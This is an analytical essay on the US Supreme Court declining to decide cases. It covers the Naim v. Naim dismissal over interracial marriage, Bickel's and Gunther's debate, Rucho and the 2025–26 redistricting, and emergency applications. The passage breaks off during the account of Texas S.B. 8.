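In 1954 the Supreme Court had used its discretion to avoid the subject of interracial marriage, refusing a petition from Linnie Jackson, a Black woman whom Alabama had convicted of marrying a white man. Three justices voted to hear her case, one short of the four needed. Naim's case was harder to avoid because it came as an appeal, which the Court was required to decide unless the claim was insubstantial. Justice Harold Burton's clerk wanted to wait until anger had died down over *Brown v. Board of Education*,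 the 1954 ruling against segregated schools, but did not think the justices could honestly call Naim's claim insubstantial. Justice John Marshall Harlan's clerk had the same doubt but recommended dismissing the appeal anyway.

In a memorandum that he read to the other justices on 4 November 1955, Justice Felix Frankfurter argued that the Court should avoid ruling on interracial marriage. He claimed that the Court in practice already treated appeals much like petitions for certiorari, though he admitted that he had not counted the cases. He also conceded that he was not calling the question "obviously insubstantial". He wrote that moral considerations favoured dismissal and conflicted with technical ones. *Deciding on Doctrine* (Schoff 2009) reports that he feared a ruling would risk "thwarting or seriously handicapping" the enforcement of *Brown*.

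The justices voted five to four that day to dismiss. Burton, Harlan, Tom Clark and Sherman Minton sided with Frankfurter, while Chief Justice Earl Warren, Hugo Black, William Douglas and Stanley Reed wanted to hear the appeal. Four votes would have been enough to grant a petition for certiorari, which the Court was free to deny. Naim's appeal was dismissed despite having four votes, even though the Court had no such discretion over appeals.

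A week later Warren and Reed joined the five in a compromise. The Court set aside the Virginia judgment and told the state's highest court to send the case back to Portsmouth, because the record was unclear about the couple's ties to Virginia when they married and when they returned. Black and Douglas disagreed but did not publish dissents. Douglas's clerk had advised him that keeping up "a front of unanimity" was more important.

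In January 1956 the Virginia court refused to comply. It held that the record was clear enough and that state law gave it no way to reopen a finished case. The *Richmond News Leader* praised this as "an admirable action" against the Supreme Court. Carliner asked the justices to take the case. On 9 March they divided five to four, along the same lines as in November. They then dismissed the appeal in an unsigned order, reasoning that the Virginia court's response left the case "devoid of a properly presented federal question." Warren had a dissent drafted that called the dismissal "completely impermissible," but he never published it.

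### Whether the justices had a legal reason

The 1955 order can be defended as ordinary legal caution. If neither spouse had lived in Virginia at the time of the wedding, the justices might have settled the case by deciding when one state must respect another's marriages, without deciding whether a state may ban interracial marriage. Schoff cites the legal scholar Mark Strasser for the view that the justices may really have thought the couple's residence mattered. Carliner had given them some basis for thinking so by arguing at trial that Ruby Naim's presence in Virginia was only "intermittent and transitory". But he made that argument to contest the trial court's jurisdiction, and testimony from both sides undercut it.

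The 1956 dismissal is much harder to defend. Even if the couple's ties to Virginia had been a real obstacle in November, the Virginia court's refusal to investigate them did not remove the constitutional question. The justices could have assumed the facts as the state court found them and decided that question.

Dorr also suggests that Carliner gave Frankfurter a way to avoid the case. Carliner argued that states could not make marriage depend on race at all, but never attacked the eugenic theory that supposedly made Virginia's categories reasonable. He also agreed to a statement of facts that specified the couple's races, after insisting at trial that nobody could prove Ruby Naim was entirely white. These choices probably helped him lose in Virginia, but they are a weaker explanation for what the Supreme Court did. Burton's clerk doubted that the missing evidence made the question any less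 substantial, and Douglas's clerk thought the record was adequate.

The Naims themselves may also have hurt the appeal's chances. Lew (2024) argues in *A Less than Perfect Union* that courts favour challengers who fit conventional ideas of an American family, as Richard and Mildred Loving later did, and that prejudice against marriages between Chinese men and white women made the Naims poor candidates. They were certainly awkward candidates, since the wife wanted the marriage to end and each spouse accused the other of infidelity. But the surviving memoranda focus on *Brown* and the Court's procedure, and a year earlier the justices had also turned away Linnie Jackson, whose marriage, like the Lovings', was between a white man and a woman who was not white.

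### What stayed in force

The status quo was each state's existing law, so the dismissal protected bans wherever they existed. Its effects went well beyond the Naims. About four years later, in response to a county clerk's inquiry, Virginia's attorney general said the clerk could not issue a marriage licence to a white man and a Vietnamese woman. A couple whose state refused to recognize their marriage could lose inheritance rights, Social Security benefits and the right to file taxes jointly, and their children could be legally illegitimate.

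Mildred Jeter and Richard Loving married in Washington, D.C., in 1958 and went home to Virginia. The state convicted them in January 1959, and the judge suspended a one-year prison sentence on condition that they leave the state and not return together for 25 years. When the Supreme Court finally ruled in their favour in 1967, sixteen states still had bans, all in the South or on its borders. Legislatures in the other states had repealed theirs.

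The Supreme Court never held in *Naim* that the Constitution allowed states to restrict marriage by race. Dorr writes that it "effectively upheld" this power, which describes what couples experienced but overstates what the justices did. In their order, the justices avoided even calling Naim's claim insubstantial, which lawyers could have read as a ruling against it. Leaving a result in place is not the same as approving it, and in 1950 the justices had themselves insisted that refusing a petition for certiorari implied nothing about who was right.

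In practice, declining to decide the case was hard to separate from upholding the ban. Virginia's highest court had approved the ban in a full opinion in *Naim v. Naim*, and the Supreme Court's dismissal of the appeal left both the opinion and the statute in place. When the Lovings appealed their convictions, the Virginia court followed *Naim* and upheld the ban again in 1966. Whatever the justices thought of the earlier ruling, the Virginia court could rely on it only because they had let it stand.

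A refusal by the Supreme Court to rule would have had the opposite effect in California, where the state's highest court had struck down its ban on interracial marriage in 1948. If the losing side had appealed and the justices had declined to decide the case, interracial couples would have gone on marrying. The minimum wage cases of 1917 and 1936 had followed the same pattern.

### Bickel's passive virtues

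Alexander Bickel, a Yale law professor and former Frankfurter clerk, gave the best-known defence of such avoidance. In a 1961 article, he gave the name "passive virtues" to the techniques a court uses to avoid ruling on the substance of a dispute, and he developed the theory in *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962). The techniques include refusing certiorari, finding that the person suing lacks a sufficient stake in the dispute, and finding that the dispute is not yet ready for a court.

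People usually assume that a court reviewing a law must either strike it down or uphold it. Bickel replied that it can also do neither. This third option matters because a ruling that a law is constitutional does more than leave the law alone: it tells the public that the law is consistent with the nation's principles. Applied to Virginia's ban in 1955, the options look like this:

| Action by the Supreme Court | Effect on the ban | What later judges would inherit |
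|---|---|---|
| Strike it down | Virginia could no longer lawfully enforce it | A precedent against racial tests for marriage |
| Uphold it | It remains | A precedent in favour, which a later Court would have to overrule |
| Do neither | It remains | No new precedent from the Supreme Court |

A couple in Norfolk would have noticed no immediate difference between the Court upholding Virginia's ban and declining to rule on it. Bickel's argument concerns the later effects, and the history of marriage bans supports it. In *Pace v. Alabama* (1883), the Court had upheld a law that punished sex outside marriage more harshly when the partners were of different races, reasoning that both partners received the same sentence. More than seventy years later, Virginia's attorney general cited *Pace* against Naim as proof that the Supreme Court had approved bans on interracial marriage, though the case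 had not concerned marriage.

Bickel had several reasons for wanting a court to wait. He thought judges understand a problem better after they have seen it in several forms and other people have argued about it. He also urged prudence, because a court has no army or money to spend, and its rulings take effect only if other officials and most of the public accept them. A ruling that nobody obeys may weaken the court's authority over other matters. He compared the justices' position to that of Abraham Lincoln, who before the Civil War held that slavery was wrong in principle but did not demand its immediate abolition everywhere.

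His third reason was that avoidance keeps public debate going. If the justices do not rule, legislators and voters remain responsible for the question and may settle it themselves. Some states did repeal their marriage bans between 1955 and 1967, but no legislature in the Deep South was going to do so, and Southern states prevented many of the Black residents affected by the bans from voting.

Bickel considered it unthinkable for the Court to uphold Virginia's ban after *Brown*. But he also thought striking it down in 1955 would have been unwise, because opponents of integrated schools were already warning that they would lead to intermarriage, and because Black Americans as a group were not pressing the issue. Dorr's account supports the second reason. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which had won *Brown*, stayed out of *Naim*, and its lawyer Thurgood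 Marshall disliked the timing of the case. Its executive secretary, Roy Wilkins, called marriage a personal matter on which the organization took no position. Black newspapers barely covered the case until the Virginia court defied the Supreme Court.

When a court delays ruling on a law, the harm depends on how actively officials enforce it. In *Poe v. Ullman* (1961), which Bickel also discussed, the justices declined to rule on Connecticut's ban on contraceptives, partly because the state had hardly ever prosecuted anyone under it. The delay still did harm because the law kept birth control clinics closed, but the state was not prosecuting married couples. Virginia, by contrast, enforced its ban on interracial marriage by refusing licences, annulling marriages and banishing the Lovings.

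### Gunther's objection

The legal scholar Herbert Wechsler had already written in 1959 that the dismissal of *Naim* was "wholly without basis in the law." Gerald Gunther, who had been one of Warren's clerks, turned this into an objection to Bickel's whole theory in a 1964 article, "The Subtle Vices of the 'Passive Virtues'". (Leah Litman's "The Passive Vices" later adapted the phrase to emergency rulings.)

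Gunther objected that Bickel wanted courts to treat the limits on their power as optional, invoking them whenever a ruling seemed unwise. He accepted that courts should follow real limits, such as the rule that a person who sues must have suffered some injury. He also accepted the refusal of certiorari, because Congress had given the justices that discretion. He mocked Bickel's position as a hundred per cent insistence on principle, twenty per cent of the time, because Bickel required judges to act on principle when deciding whether a law is constitutional but allowed them to act on expediency when deciding whether to answer that question.

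This kind of avoidance also does damage outside the case. A court that dismisses an appeal for a reason it does not believe leaves behind a false statement of law, and later litigants with sound appeals may lose because of it. Justices who ignore an obligation that Congress imposed on them are also claiming a power rather than showing restraint. Gunther wrote before scholars could read the justices' private papers, which strengthen his case. Frankfurter would not say that Naim's question was insubstantial, which was the main lawful reason for dismissing an appeal without deciding it.

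In *McLaughlin v. Florida* (1964), the Court found a lawful way to delay ruling on interracial marriage. Florida had fined an unmarried interracial couple $150 each and sentenced them to 30 days in jail for living together, under a law that applied only to such couples. The justices struck down that law and rejected the reasoning of *Pace*. They did not have to invent a defect in the record to avoid the marriage question, because they could free the couple without deciding whether Florida could also forbid them to marry. This approach allows much of the delay Bickel wanted and meets most of Gunther's objection. It was not available in *Naim*, where the only dispute was over the marriage itself.

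### Deutsch and the second face of power

In 1968 the legal scholar Jan Deutsch brought Bachrach and Baratz's concept into the study of the Court with his article "Neutrality, Legitimacy, and the Supreme Court". The article used political science to examine the dispute over whether judges can decide by neutral principles. Bachrach and Baratz had not yet widened their definition of a nondecision.

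Their general argument applies easily to courts. A scholar who studies only published opinions will miss the power justices exercise by choosing which questions to answer. The 1963 definition fits less well because it excludes deciding not to decide, which is what the justices did when they dismissed *Naim*. Under the 1970 definition, the dismissal would count as a nondecision only if it thwarted a challenge to the justices' own values or interests. One can argue that it did for Frankfurter, who wanted to protect the Court from political attack, but he was not defending an interest of his own in racially separate marriage.

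The clearer examples of suppressed demands occurred outside the courtroom. Carliner delayed filing the appeal so that the justices would not take it up before their October 1955 term, because friends in the government thought the subject too dangerous so soon after *Brown*. One of them, Philip Elman, worked in the Solicitor General's office, which represents the federal government before the Court. He thought Virginia's law plainly unconstitutional, but his office stayed out of the case, and he told Frankfurter privately that the time was wrong. The NAACP held back for fear of what *Naim* would do to the enforcement of *Brown*. These are anticipated reactions in Friedrich's sense, since several of the ban's most capable opponents kept quiet because they feared white Southern resistance, more than anything the justices might do to them.

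### What a ruling in 1955 might have done

The recorded votes in *Naim* were on whether to take the case, so they do not show how the justices would have decided it. Reed, for instance, could have wanted to hear the appeal and then voted to uphold the ban. Frankfurter believed that *Brown* applied only to education and that judges should examine other racial classifications one by one.

Even so, a ruling against the ban looks more likely than one in its favour. *Brown* had been unanimous, and in the same term as *Naim* the justices struck down segregation on public beaches and golf courses in brief orders that simply cited it. The five members of the 1955 Court who were still serving in 1967 all voted for the Lovings, including Clark and Harlan, who had voted to dismiss Naim's appeal. Those five would have been a majority in 1955 too, though twelve years of civil rights struggle may have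 changed their minds.

If that is right, there was fairly little danger in this case that the Court would approve the ban, though that danger is the most original part of Bickel's theory. A split decision was a more realistic danger. The justices had worked hard to be unanimous in *Brown*, and a five-to-four ruling on marriage would have shown segregationists that the Court could be divided.

The main argument for delay is therefore that a ruling against marriage bans would have threatened *Brown*, and the fear was reasonable. Schoff cites polls in which more than 90 per cent of white Americans, even outside the South, opposed interracial marriage. Opponents of school integration constantly claimed that its real purpose was intermarriage. A lawyer arguing against segregated schools had assured the justices that a ruling for his side would not require them to strike down marriage bans, and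 Frankfurter had seemed relieved. If the justices had struck one down soon after *Brown*, segregationists would have said that their own warnings had come true.

It is much less clear that avoiding *Naim* helped, because resistance to *Brown* was strong anyway. In March 1956, the month of the dismissal, more than a hundred Southern members of Congress signed the Southern Manifesto against the decision. In the 1963–64 school year, only about one Black child in a hundred in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. A ruling on marriage might have made resistance even worse, leading to more violence or an attempt in Congress to limit the Court's powers.

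Delay also damaged the Court's authority, which it was supposed to protect. The Virginia court refused to obey the justices' order, and they let the refusal stand. Carliner told them this was the third time in its history that the Virginia court had failed to carry out one of their mandates. Douglas's clerk had warned that a second evasion would make it look obvious that the Court was running away from its duty. Schoff quotes the legal historian Michael Klarman's judgment that most of the justices apparently preferred humiliation by state judges to stoking the fires that *Brown* had lit.

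A ruling on marriage would also have been simpler to carry out than *Brown*. To integrate its schools, a district had to reassign thousands of children and teachers, and local boards could stall for years. A couple needed a clerk to issue a licence and a prosecutor not to charge them, and a federal judge could order either one. Couples would still have faced hostile neighbours and employers, and many might not have dared to use the right. But the Lovings, who were willing to go home to Virginia as husband and wife in 1958, would have had a precedent to cite in their defence.

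Most Americans still did not approve of interracial marriage after the Court's delay. Gallup found that 4 per cent approved of marriages between white and Black people in 1958, and only 20 per cent in 1968, the year after *Loving*. The politics around the Court had changed more than public opinion. Congress had passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so the defence of *Brown* depended less heavily on the Court, and Frankfurter had retired in 1962. The Court's position had improved, but the couples who waited had no say in the delay.

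## The Supreme Court and partisan election maps, 2019–2026

In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal courts cannot hear a claim that a state drew its election districts to favour one party. The justices explained at length why they would not rule, whereas they had dismissed *Naim* in a short unsigned order. This decision not to decide also went further than the dismissal of *Naim*, because it closed the federal courts to all later claims of the same kind, while Bickel's passive virtues were meant to give a court time.

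### How a map turns votes into seats

States draw districts of equal population, each of which elects one member of the House of Representatives. Gerrymandering means drawing the lines to produce a particular result, usually as many seats as possible for the party in control. Mapmakers "pack" some of the other party's supporters into a few districts, which that party wins by huge margins, and "crack" the rest by spreading them over many districts where they are too few to win. According to *Dumb and dummymander* (Schaller, 2026), the other party might have 75 to 95 percent of the voters in a packed district, while the mapmaker's party has about 55 percent in each of the others.

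Suppose a state has five districts with 100 voters each, and its 500 voters split evenly between Party A and Party B.

| Purpose of the map | Party A's voters in each district | Seats A wins | Seats A wins if 8 voters in every district switch to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most seats for A | 22, 57, 57, 57, 57 | 4 | 0 |
| Most seats for B | 78, 43, 43, 43, 43 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety for all five sitting members, three of them from A | 70, 70, 70, 20, 20 | 3 | 3 |

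Party A can win four seats or one with the same 250 votes. The first map is also risky for A, because A wins its four seats by thin margins and would lose them all in a bad year. Americans call a gerrymander that fails in this way a dummymander. The third map protects incumbents of both parties and keeps the existing balance between the parties.

### The North Carolina and Maryland maps

In 2016 the Republicans who controlled North Carolina's legislature told their mapmaker to aim for ten Republican seats and three Democratic. One of the two committee chairmen said he thought "electing Republicans is better than electing Democrats" and that he had settled for ten seats because he did not believe a map with eleven was possible.

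The companion case, *Lamone v. Benisek*, came from Maryland, where Democrats had redrawn the state's eight districts in 2011. Governor Martin O'Malley later testified that he wanted to flip one Republican seat so that the delegation would have seven Democrats and one Republican. The mapmakers chose the Sixth District, which a Republican had held for nearly two decades. They needed to remove only about 10,000 residents to equalize its population, but they moved roughly 360,000 people out and 350,000 in. A Democrat won the seat in 2012.

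Voters from the disadvantaged party sued in each state and won in the lower federal courts. The Supreme Court then ordered those courts to dismiss both cases. When the justices divided equally over Oregon's minimum wage in 1917, or turned away Ham Say Naim, the winner in the lower court kept the victory. In *Rucho* the voters lost their lower-court victories, because a court without jurisdiction cannot strike down a map. The refusal preserved the status quo, the map each legislature had enacted, and so helped the people who had drawn it.

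### Roberts on standards

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, did not defend the maps. He called them highly partisan by any measure, and accepted that extreme gerrymanders produce results that "reasonably seem unjust". His argument began with the framers' decision to give districting to political bodies. Legislators may therefore take some account of party, and a judge has to decide when they have taken too much. That requires a baseline of fairness, and Roberts thought each of the obvious candidates was a political choice:

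- **Competitive districts.** If most districts are close, a small statewide lead can give one party nearly all the seats.
- **Seats in proportion to votes.** The Constitution does not require this, and a mapmaker would have to pack and crack voters to achieve it.
- **Traditional criteria**, such as compact districts, undivided towns and protection for incumbents. Protecting incumbents "enshrines a particular partisan distribution", and a party whose voters crowd into cities may end up packed even if nobody intends it.

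A judge who chose one of these would still have to say how far a map may depart from it. Roberts concluded that federal judges have "no license" to shift power from one party to the other. He suggested other remedies, which Constitutional Law Reporter (2019) lists as state courts applying state law, independent commissions and Congress.

This is the same baseline problem as in the wage cases, and Roberts treated it as a reason for courts not to rule. But the problem remains when they don't rule, because the legislature's map then takes effect. Justice Anthony Kennedy had warned in 2004 that a ruling based on traditional criteria would "unavoidably have significant political effect, whether intended or not", and this is also true of a refusal to rule.

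### Kagan's dissent

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, argued that voters can normally remove politicians whose actions they dislike, but a gerrymander weakens their votes, and the politicians who could fix the map owe their seats to it. She therefore thought voters needed judges here more than almost anywhere else. She also thought the danger was growing, because mapmakers with detailed data can now generate thousands of maps and pick the one that most favors their party. An unchanged rule against federal review would then permit more extreme gerrymanders over time, much as an unchanged minimum wage buys less as prices rise.

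Kagan argued that judges did have a standard, since lower courts had been using one against maps drawn by both parties. Challengers had to prove that the mapmakers meant to entrench their party and that the map had a large effect. To measure the effect, the courts compared the map with what the state would have drawn using its own geography and criteria, leaving out partisan gain. In North Carolina, the evidence included 3,000 randomly generated maps based on that geography and those criteria. The legislature's map was more skewed than all of them, and Kagan concluded that this was too much.

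Kagan's test largely resolves Roberts's first difficulty, because the judge takes the baseline from the state. It resolves the second only for extreme maps. A map more skewed than all 3,000 alternatives is an easy case, but one more skewed than 2,500 is not, and a careful legislature could draw a map just within whatever limit the courts set. Kagan accepted that her test would catch only the worst gerrymanders.

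### Seidman's defence of the result

In *Rucho Is Right—But for the Wrong Reasons*, the legal scholar Louis Michael Seidman argues that Roberts reached the right result with a dreadful opinion. He points out that judges constantly draw lines that the Constitution does not contain. For example, the Supreme Court has held that a suspect's request for a lawyer stops protecting him from renewed questioning 14 days after he leaves custody. It also presumes that state legislative districts are equal enough if their populations differ by less than 10 percent.

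One possible limit on partisan maps uses the efficiency gap, which compares the votes each party wastes. A vote is wasted if it goes to a loser, or to a winner who already has a bare majority. In the map above drawn to give Party A the most seats, Party A wastes 46 votes and Party B wastes 199. The difference of 153 votes is about 31 percent of all votes cast. The test's leading proponents suggested a limit of 8 percent for state legislatures and two seats for a state's congressional delegation.

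Seidman's own reason for wanting the Court to stay out was that he distrusted the justices. Even a good test would be applied by a Supreme Court that he thought had usually defended the most regressive forces in American society. The justices might adopt a test so weak that it approved nearly every map, which would legitimize gerrymandering. They might forbid maps that balance the parties, on the ground that such maps leave some voters in districts they cannot win. Or they might weaken the representation of racial minorities to make maps fairer to Democrats and Republicans. He complained that liberal scholars move from "the political system is unfair" to "the Supreme Court should fix it" without showing that the Court would make things better.

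This argument resembles Bickel's worry about a ruling that approves a bad law, and it is stronger here than in *Naim*, where the justices were unlikely to uphold the marriage ban. But it depends on predicting how particular judges would rule. In 2019 the lower courts had already struck down both maps, and those rulings could have stood if one more justice had joined Kagan. Seidman's preferred alternative was organizing, protesting and voting, but Kagan said a gerrymander undermines voting.

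### State courts and commissions

Roberts's alternatives worked in some states and failed in others. In 2022 North Carolina's highest court struck down a new Republican map under the state constitution and imposed one drawn by court-appointed experts. Voters elected seven Democrats and seven Republicans that year. The court then reversed itself and held, as the U.S. Supreme Court had, that it could not hear claims of partisan gerrymandering. Trende (2026), in *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?*, recounts that the legislature replaced the experts' map with one that gave Republicans ten of the 14 seats, and later with one designed to give them 11.

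In Utah, by contrast, a trial judge found that the map broke the state's anti-gerrymandering law, and imposed a new one with a Democratic district in Salt Lake City.

While federal courts stay out, a state that uses a commission to restrain its own majority party helps the other party nationally, which gives the majority a reason to abandon the commission. California had given its congressional map to a commission, so its Democratic legislature could not draw more seats for its party, while Texas Republicans had no such limit. Congress could bind every state at once, but a bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, like the minimum wage bills, and the approval of House members elected under the existing maps.

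### The redrawing of 2025 and 2026

States usually redraw their districts once a decade, after the census. In the summer of 2025, President Trump called on Texas to redraw early so that five more seats would favor Republicans. According to Michigan Public (2025), Democratic legislators walked out for over two weeks to delay the vote. California's voters then approved a map meant to turn five Republican seats Democratic. States had not competed to redraw their maps in this way since the 1960s.

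Other states followed. PBS's *Republicans won the redistricting battle* reported that by June 2026 Republicans thought they could win up to 16 more seats from new maps in eight states, and Democrats up to six from California and Utah. Ohio's constitution required it to redraw its map, and a court forced Utah to redraw its own. Virginia's voters approved a map that favoured Democrats, but the state's supreme court overturned the result. Missouri's new Republican map did not take effect in time for the election.

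Control of a legislature did not always lead to a new map. In *Election Shows that Democrats Destroyed Trump’s Gerrymandering Scheme* (2026), John Bisognano, who runs the National Democratic Redistricting Committee, lists six states where Republicans gave up on redrawing the map, including Indiana, Kansas and Georgia, and credits public opposition. One would expect a Democratic party group to conclude this, but public opposition is also the kind of political check that Seidman hoped for.

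Some of the new maps depended on a second Supreme Court ruling, *Louisiana v. Callais*, which cut back the reach of the Voting Rights Act in April 2026. The Act had required certain states to maintain districts in which Black voters could elect the candidates they preferred. Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026) reports that the ruling opened the way for Louisiana, Alabama and Tennessee to target such districts. The Court relied on *Callais* in an emergency order on Alabama's map, issued before the litigation ended, and Alabama voted in November under lines that made the district of Shomari Figures, a Black Democrat, more Republican.

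*Callais* was a decision on the merits, but it made the Court's refusal to decide in *Rucho* matter more. Most Black voters in the South support Democrats, so a legislature that breaks up a Black district usually removes a Democratic seat as well. While the Voting Rights Act protected the district, the legislature's partisan motive made little difference. Once that protection weakened, the voters who lost the district could not bring a federal claim of partisan gerrymandering instead. *Callais* supports Seidman's low expectations of the justices, but it also shows that keeping them out of partisan claims did not stop them from reducing minority representation by other means.

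### What the maps did in November 2026

Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 House seats, their highest total since 2008. Pagel's *The post-midterms analysis* (2026) puts their lead in the national House vote at about 13 points. In Alabama, Figures kept his seat with nearly 54 percent of the vote, according to News From The States' *Trump’s gerrymandering push flops as Democrats win redrawn seats* (2026).

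Many commentators concluded that the redrawing had backfired. CNN's Aaron Blake, quoted in Political Wire's *What the GOP Gerrymandering Backfire Means for 2028* (2026), counts only two Republican wins in the 15 districts the party had redrawn for itself, with another district, in Louisiana, going to a runoff. Republicans also lost at least six seats they had held in North Carolina. These figures compare the result with the party's hopes or with the seats it held before. Measuring the effect of the maps requires a comparison with the result the same voters would have produced under the old lines.

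Sean Trende, an elections analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, made a rough estimate a few days after the vote. He compared the 2026 House margin with the 2024 presidential margin in each district on a state's new map, then applied the state's median change to its old districts. In North Carolina, the median change was about 17.4 points towards Democrats.

| State | Result on the new map | Estimate for the old map |
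|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | 10 Democrats, 4 Republicans | 10 Democrats, 4 Republicans |
| Texas | Republicans lost one seat overall | They would probably have done no better |
| California | Democrats gained about five seats | Democrats would have gained four or five |
| Utah | Democrats gained one seat | Democrats might have gained three |

If these estimates are right, California's retaliatory redistricting gained Democrats at most one seat, and Utah's court-ordered map, which appeared to favor Democrats, may have saved two Republican seats. The map packed Democratic voters into one Salt Lake City district, which left the other three safe enough for Republicans to hold despite the swing.

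Trende called the method imperfect. It assumes that the old districts would have attracted similar candidates and that incumbents were not hurt by facing unfamiliar voters. He also wrote before all the votes were counted. In *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, Rakich (2026) later also found that Republicans won several more House seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. They gained seats in Texas and Florida, though their new map in North Carolina may have backfired. The best estimate is therefore that redistricting gained Republicans a few seats, far too few to change control of the House.

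The election also tested Kagan's claim that modern gerrymanders entrench politicians. She had written that North Carolina would elect ten Republicans and three Democrats "however the political winds blow", though elsewhere in the dissent she made an exception for "the most titanic shifts". The state has since gained a seat and changed its map several times, but a later Republican gerrymander there failed in a very large shift. That result fits her qualified claim, because voters needed a landslide to throw out the party that drew the lines.

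### An even rule with an uneven effect

*Rucho* was even-handed in form, since the justices threw out challenges to a Republican map and a Democratic map for the same reason. All five justices in the majority were Republican appointees and all four dissenters were Democratic appointees, so a critic may suspect a partisan motive, but the ruling's effect can be determined without knowing the motive.

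Maryland's House delegation had six Democrats and two Republicans before the state redrew its districts. Suppose that a North Carolina map drawn without regard to party would have given Republicans seven of the 13 seats, roughly in line with their bare majority of the vote.

| State | Republican seats without the gerrymander | Republican seats with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | 7 of 13 | 10 of 13 | +3 |
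| Maryland | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | −1 |
| Both | 9 of 21 | 11 of 21 | +2 |

The same rule protected the party in power in each state, and Republicans had a net gain of two seats because they controlled the state with more seats to gain. If the parties had swapped legislatures, Democrats would have gained from the same ruling.

The rule protects a legislature's choice of map, whether or not that map protects incumbents in Congress. Maryland's Democrats used this freedom to unseat a Republican incumbent, and Texas Republicans used it to target Democratic seats. A legislature can also make every sitting member safe, as in the third map of the five-district example. If every state did that, the national balance between the parties would stay roughly the same, preserving any advantage one party already had.

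The national partisan advantage has varied widely, although the Supreme Court has never struck down a map as a partisan gerrymander. Political scientist Chris Warshaw, interviewed by Sentinel Colorado, compares the number of seats each party won with the number expected from its votes. Republicans won about 25 more House seats than expected in 2016 and about ten more in 2020. The maps states drew after the 2020 census were nearly balanced nationally. Some of the earlier advantage may have come from where people live, which no court ruling would change.

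The redrawing of 2025 and 2026 then upset that balance. Republicans had more places to redraw maps and, by Bisognano's count, sought seats in at least 14 states. Axios calculated in June 2026 that Kamala Harris, who lost the 2024 presidential election by 1.5 points, had carried 205 House districts under the old lines and would have carried 200 under the new ones. It added that the tilt was not extreme by historical standards. A difference of five districts mattered little in a year when Democrats led by 13 points, but it would have been enough to decide control of the House in 2024, when Democrats fell three seats short of a majority.

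Comparing the 2026 result with maps drawn without regard to party in every state gives a much larger figure. The New York Times, in an analysis that Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026) quotes, estimated that Democrats might then have come close to two-thirds of the House, with nearly 20 more seats in Texas, Florida and Georgia alone. Two-thirds is 290 seats, some 30 more than they won. But the alternative to *Rucho* in 2019 was Kagan's test, which would have struck down only the most extreme gerrymanders, and Seidman doubted that the justices would have applied even that faithfully. Republicans therefore probably owed well under 30 seats to the Court's refusal itself.

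The maps remain in place after the election, and Trende expects them to work better for Republicans in a less hostile year. If Democrats win control of a state legislature before then, *Rucho* leaves them equally free to redraw that state's map in their own favor.

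## Emergency applications to the Supreme Court, 2021–2026

In *Rucho*, the Supreme Court refused to hear a whole class of claims. It cannot do the same with emergency applications, which ask the justices to block a law, or to restore one that a lower court has blocked, while a lawsuit over it continues. If the justices grant an application, people have to follow a different rule from that day on. If they deny it or don't answer, events continue on their existing course, often for years.

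### How an application reaches the justices

People who challenge a new law can ask the trial judge for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops officials from enforcing the law until the case ends. If the judge issues one, the government can ask the appeals court for a stay, which suspends the judge's order. If the judge refuses, the challengers can ask the appeals court for an injunction. Whoever loses there can then apply to a Supreme Court justice, who may rule alone or refer the application to all nine.

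The Congressional Research Service's *The "Interim Docket" or "Shadow Docket"* (2026) explains that the parties file short briefs on a tight schedule, and the justices seldom hear argument and often give no reasons. The justices are supposed to weigh whether the applicant is likely to win in the end, whether it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, how much a stay would injure others, and where the public interest lies.

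The Supreme Court's *Docket for 26A416* (2026) shows the usual pace of an emergency application. A district judge had blocked a policy that cut off some gender-affirming care for transgender prisoners, and on 28 September 2026 the Trump administration asked the Court to let it resume the policy. Chief Justice Roberts gave the prisoners ten days to respond, and the administration replied a day later. The Court denied the request on 21 October in *Trump v. Kingdom* (2026), a two-sentence order. The order gave no reason, and neither did Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, who noted that they would have granted the request.

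### Grant or deny

Idaho's Vulnerable Child Protection Act of 2023 banned surgery and medication meant to change a child's sex, starting on 1 January 2024. Two transgender minors and their parents sued. Six days before the law was due to take effect, a federal judge stopped Idaho from enforcing any part of it against anyone. The state then asked the Supreme Court to let it enforce the law against everyone except the plaintiffs, and the Court agreed by a vote of 6–3 in *Labrador v. Poe* (2024).

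Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, wrote separately about how the justices should handle emergency applications. They can turn away an ordinary petition for certiorari without deciding anything, but Kavanaugh wrote that they have no authority to do this with an emergency application: "we must decide it—grant or deny." He added that either answer has large effects because a final ruling often takes one to three years or longer. If a state passes a new law on online defamation, for example, media companies need to know whether to change what they publish long before the courts decide whether the law violates free speech. Enforcing the law in the meantime may harm the companies in ways no later ruling can repair, and blocking it may do the same to the people it was meant to protect.

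Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, argued that the justices should normally not intervene, because lower-court judges know the details of a case far better and the Supreme Court is "not compelled to rise and respond" to every alleged emergency. Kavanaugh answered that routinely denying applications would give lower courts the final say, for several years, on whether a major law operates, which he called an abdication.

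Jackson's approach is a reasonable way to choose between granting and denying applications, but the Court is still making a choice, and the approach favours whoever won in the lower courts. Those winners were the families who opposed a conservative law in the Idaho case and, three years earlier, the state that had passed one in the Texas case.

### The night S.B. 8 took effect

In May 2021, when *Roe v. Wade* still protected abortion until a fetus could survive outside the womb, Texas passed S.B. 8, which banned abortion from about six weeks after a woman's last period. Private citizens, rather than state officials, would enforce the ban. Any of them could sue a person who performed or assisted a forbidden abortion, and would receive at least $10,000 for winning. People who challenge a state law in federal court usually ask for an order against the officials who enforce it, so this law was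 unusually hard to block.

Abortion clinics sued before the law took effect, and the trial judge scheduled a hearing for Monday, 30 August. The federal appeals court for the region halted the case and cancelled the hearing. The clinics applied to the Supreme Court that Monday, according to SCOTUSblog. The justices had not answered when the law took effect at midnight on Tuesday. Two hours earlier, one clinic had reported waiting rooms full of patients urgently seeking care.

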